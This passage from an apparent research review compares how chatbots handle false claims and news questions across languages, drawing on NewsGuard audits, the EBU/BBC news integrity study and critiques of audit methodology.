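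A small model still makes sense for a system that labels many passages for every claim. Amatya and Setty suggest passing its low-confidence cases to a large model. Based on their results, Amharic, Akan and Hindi are the obvious languages to start with. But this plan requires the small model's confidence to be reliable, and in *XFEVER* a similar model's confidence was less reliable outside English.

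### NewsGuard's test in seven languages

Most people who want to check a claim will ask a general chatbot rather than a specialist tool. A third of people who use chatbots for news use them to check whether a source is reliable, according to a 2026 Reuters Institute survey reported in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. This use ranks especially high in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, where chatbots may have fewer independent sources to draw on.

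In January 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested ten chatbots in several languages, including ChatGPT-4o, Grok-2, Gemini 2.0, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat. NewsGuard sells its data to AI companies as a way to reduce false answers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The failure rates below come from its report *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025). The counts assume 300 answers per language, which is consistent with every percentage.

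| Language | Failure rate | Failures out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 55.0% | 165 |
| Chinese | 51.3% | 154 |
| Spanish | 48.0% | 144 |
| German | 43.3% | 130 |
| English | 43.0% | 129 |
| Italian | 38.7% | 116 |
| French | 34.3% | 103 |

English ranked in the middle. The chatbots did better in French and Italian, which have less text online than English, so the ranking doesn't follow the amount of training data. NewsGuard attributes the Russian and Chinese results to state media, but that doesn't explain why the chatbots did worse in Spanish than in French.

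The press release doesn't say whether analysts used the same false claims in every language, though the equal number of answers per language suggests they did.

NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) counts both answers that contain a false claim and answers that avoid the question as failures. A chatbot that declined every question in Russian would have a failure rate of 100% without repeating any false claims. The published rates by language combine the two kinds of failure, so they don't show whether Russian speakers received more false claims or more refusals.

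### The same ten claims in English and Mandarin

A newer NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), avoids both problems. It measured how often 11 chatbots repeated the same ten false claims in English and Mandarin. Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had spread all ten claims, five about Taiwan and five about the West.

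For each claim, the analysts asked one neutral question and one that assumed the claim was true. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 24% of the English answers and 33% of the Mandarin ones. These figures exclude a third prompt, written as if by someone trying to produce propaganda.

The chatbots gave 220 answers in each language, so the gap is about 20 answers. Each claim accounts for 22 answers per language. One or two rumours that most chatbots debunked in English but repeated in Mandarin could therefore produce the whole gap, and a different set of ten claims might have produced a larger gap or none.

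The results for individual chatbots are based on even fewer answers, too few to rank the chatbots by language gap. Meta AI had the largest relative gap, with two false answers out of 20 in English (10%) and five out of 20 in Mandarin (25%). DeepSeek gave six false answers in English and ten in Mandarin. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin.

The subject of the claim made more difference than the language.

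| Claims about | English | Mandarin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% | 5 points |
| The West | 15% | 25% | 10 points |

Chatbots repeated falsehoods about Taiwan often in both languages. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the search results. English speakers who ask about Taiwan therefore face much of the same risk. (The two Mandarin figures average 31.5%, not the 33% reported overall, so the gap may be slightly smaller than nine points.)

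Lin and Blachez attribute the language gap to the chatbots' sources. They have some direct evidence. The Mandarin answers cited the Chinese sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times, while the English answers never cited Sputnik. Asked in Mandarin about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, Mistral's chatbot said that millions had signed it and cited the Chinese state agency Xinhua. In English, it found no credible evidence for it. But chatbots can also use unreliable sources in English. Copilot answered a question about the same petition with an article from an English-language site that French authorities have linked to Chinese state media employees.

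The product versions are uncertain. NewsGuard's list includes ChatGPT-5.5 but also Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, the versions named in the audit 18 months earlier. Newer versions of Grok and Gemini had been available for some time, so NewsGuard may have copied old labels.

Mistral's chatbot did worse in English than in French when the newspaper *Les Echos* tested it on false information about France, President Macron and his wife. It repeated the false information in 58% of its English answers and 31% of its French ones, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025). French media probably debunked those rumours more thoroughly than English-language media did. A claim may be easiest to check in the language of the country it is about, if the press there is free to report on it.

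### Ordinary news questions in 14 languages

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tests chatbots with questions about the news, which people ask more often than questions about falsehoods like NewsGuard's. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, translated where necessary, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions included "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"

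The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, when the free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant factual error or misquotation in 20%. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers.

The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across 23 groups, one for each broadcaster and language. For factual errors and misquotations, the range was 8% to 40%. Each group had about 120 answers, so chance alone would spread the share with a significant problem only from roughly 36% to 54%. The groups therefore differ by more than chance, but not necessarily because of language. According to the report, the study was not designed to compare languages, and journalists in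 some newsrooms may grade more strictly than in others.

Each broadcaster also asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, so the prompts differed slightly. If a broadcaster had a small website or little coverage of Myanmar, an assistant would have less reporting to draw on, whatever the language.

The EBU could separate some of these causes with its existing data. Four broadcasters worked in English, three in French and three in German. If rates differ as much between broadcasters working in the same language as between those working in different languages, grading standards or websites probably matter more than language. The report gives only the lowest and highest rates, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

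The report found that answers in English were more likely to include at least one link to a source, a comparison that needs no grading. The Georgian broadcaster also noticed that assistants tended to fall back on English summaries even when it asked them for its own reporting. This would make even a correct answer harder for a Georgian reader to check.

Assistants sometimes tailored their answers to the audience. Asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told the French-language Canadian broadcaster that the main targets were Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Dutch-language Belgian broadcaster that the main target was the European Union. The answers came from different assistants, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it shows how an answer can depend on where the user seems to be.

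### Separating language from search and refusals

A chatbot may do worse in Mandarin than in English because it misreads the question, finds worse pages, refuses a different share of questions or adapts its answer to the user's presumed location. Audits measure the combined effect, which is what users experience, so they are a better guide than laboratory tests to how often people receive false answers. Because audits do not separate these causes, they are a poor guide to what a developer should fix.

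How often chatbots refuse to answer can by itself change audit results considerably. In NewsGuard's regular audit, the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later (NewsGuard, 2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that in the meantime companies had let chatbots search the web and made them decline fewer questions, so the rate could have risen even if the models had not become worse at judging claims. If a chatbot refuses more questions in one language than in another, the same effect could create or hide a gap between languages.

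Web search also helped in CommunityFact, raising scores in all five languages. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run with NewsGuard, that asked chatbots 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods and did better than ordinary search engines. A similar comparison in each language would be valuable because, if a Mandarin search engine returns mostly state media, a chatbot that repeats the falsehood a third of the time might still be safer.

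Like Shah's test, NewsGuard's audits contain only false claims, so a lower rate of false answers in English may only mean that chatbots are more sceptical in English. Adding true claims to either would show whether chatbots are also better at telling true claims from false ones in English.

Auditors could learn more by running each question with web search on and off, and by giving the chatbot the same pages in both languages. They should also report refusals separately. Lin and Blachez asked neutral and leading questions about the same claims, so the rise in false answers from neutral to leading questions measures how easily a user's false assumption sways a chatbot. They already have the data to compare that rise in English and Mandarin, which would give a rough version of the extra attack loss, but their article reports only combined results for the two kinds of question.
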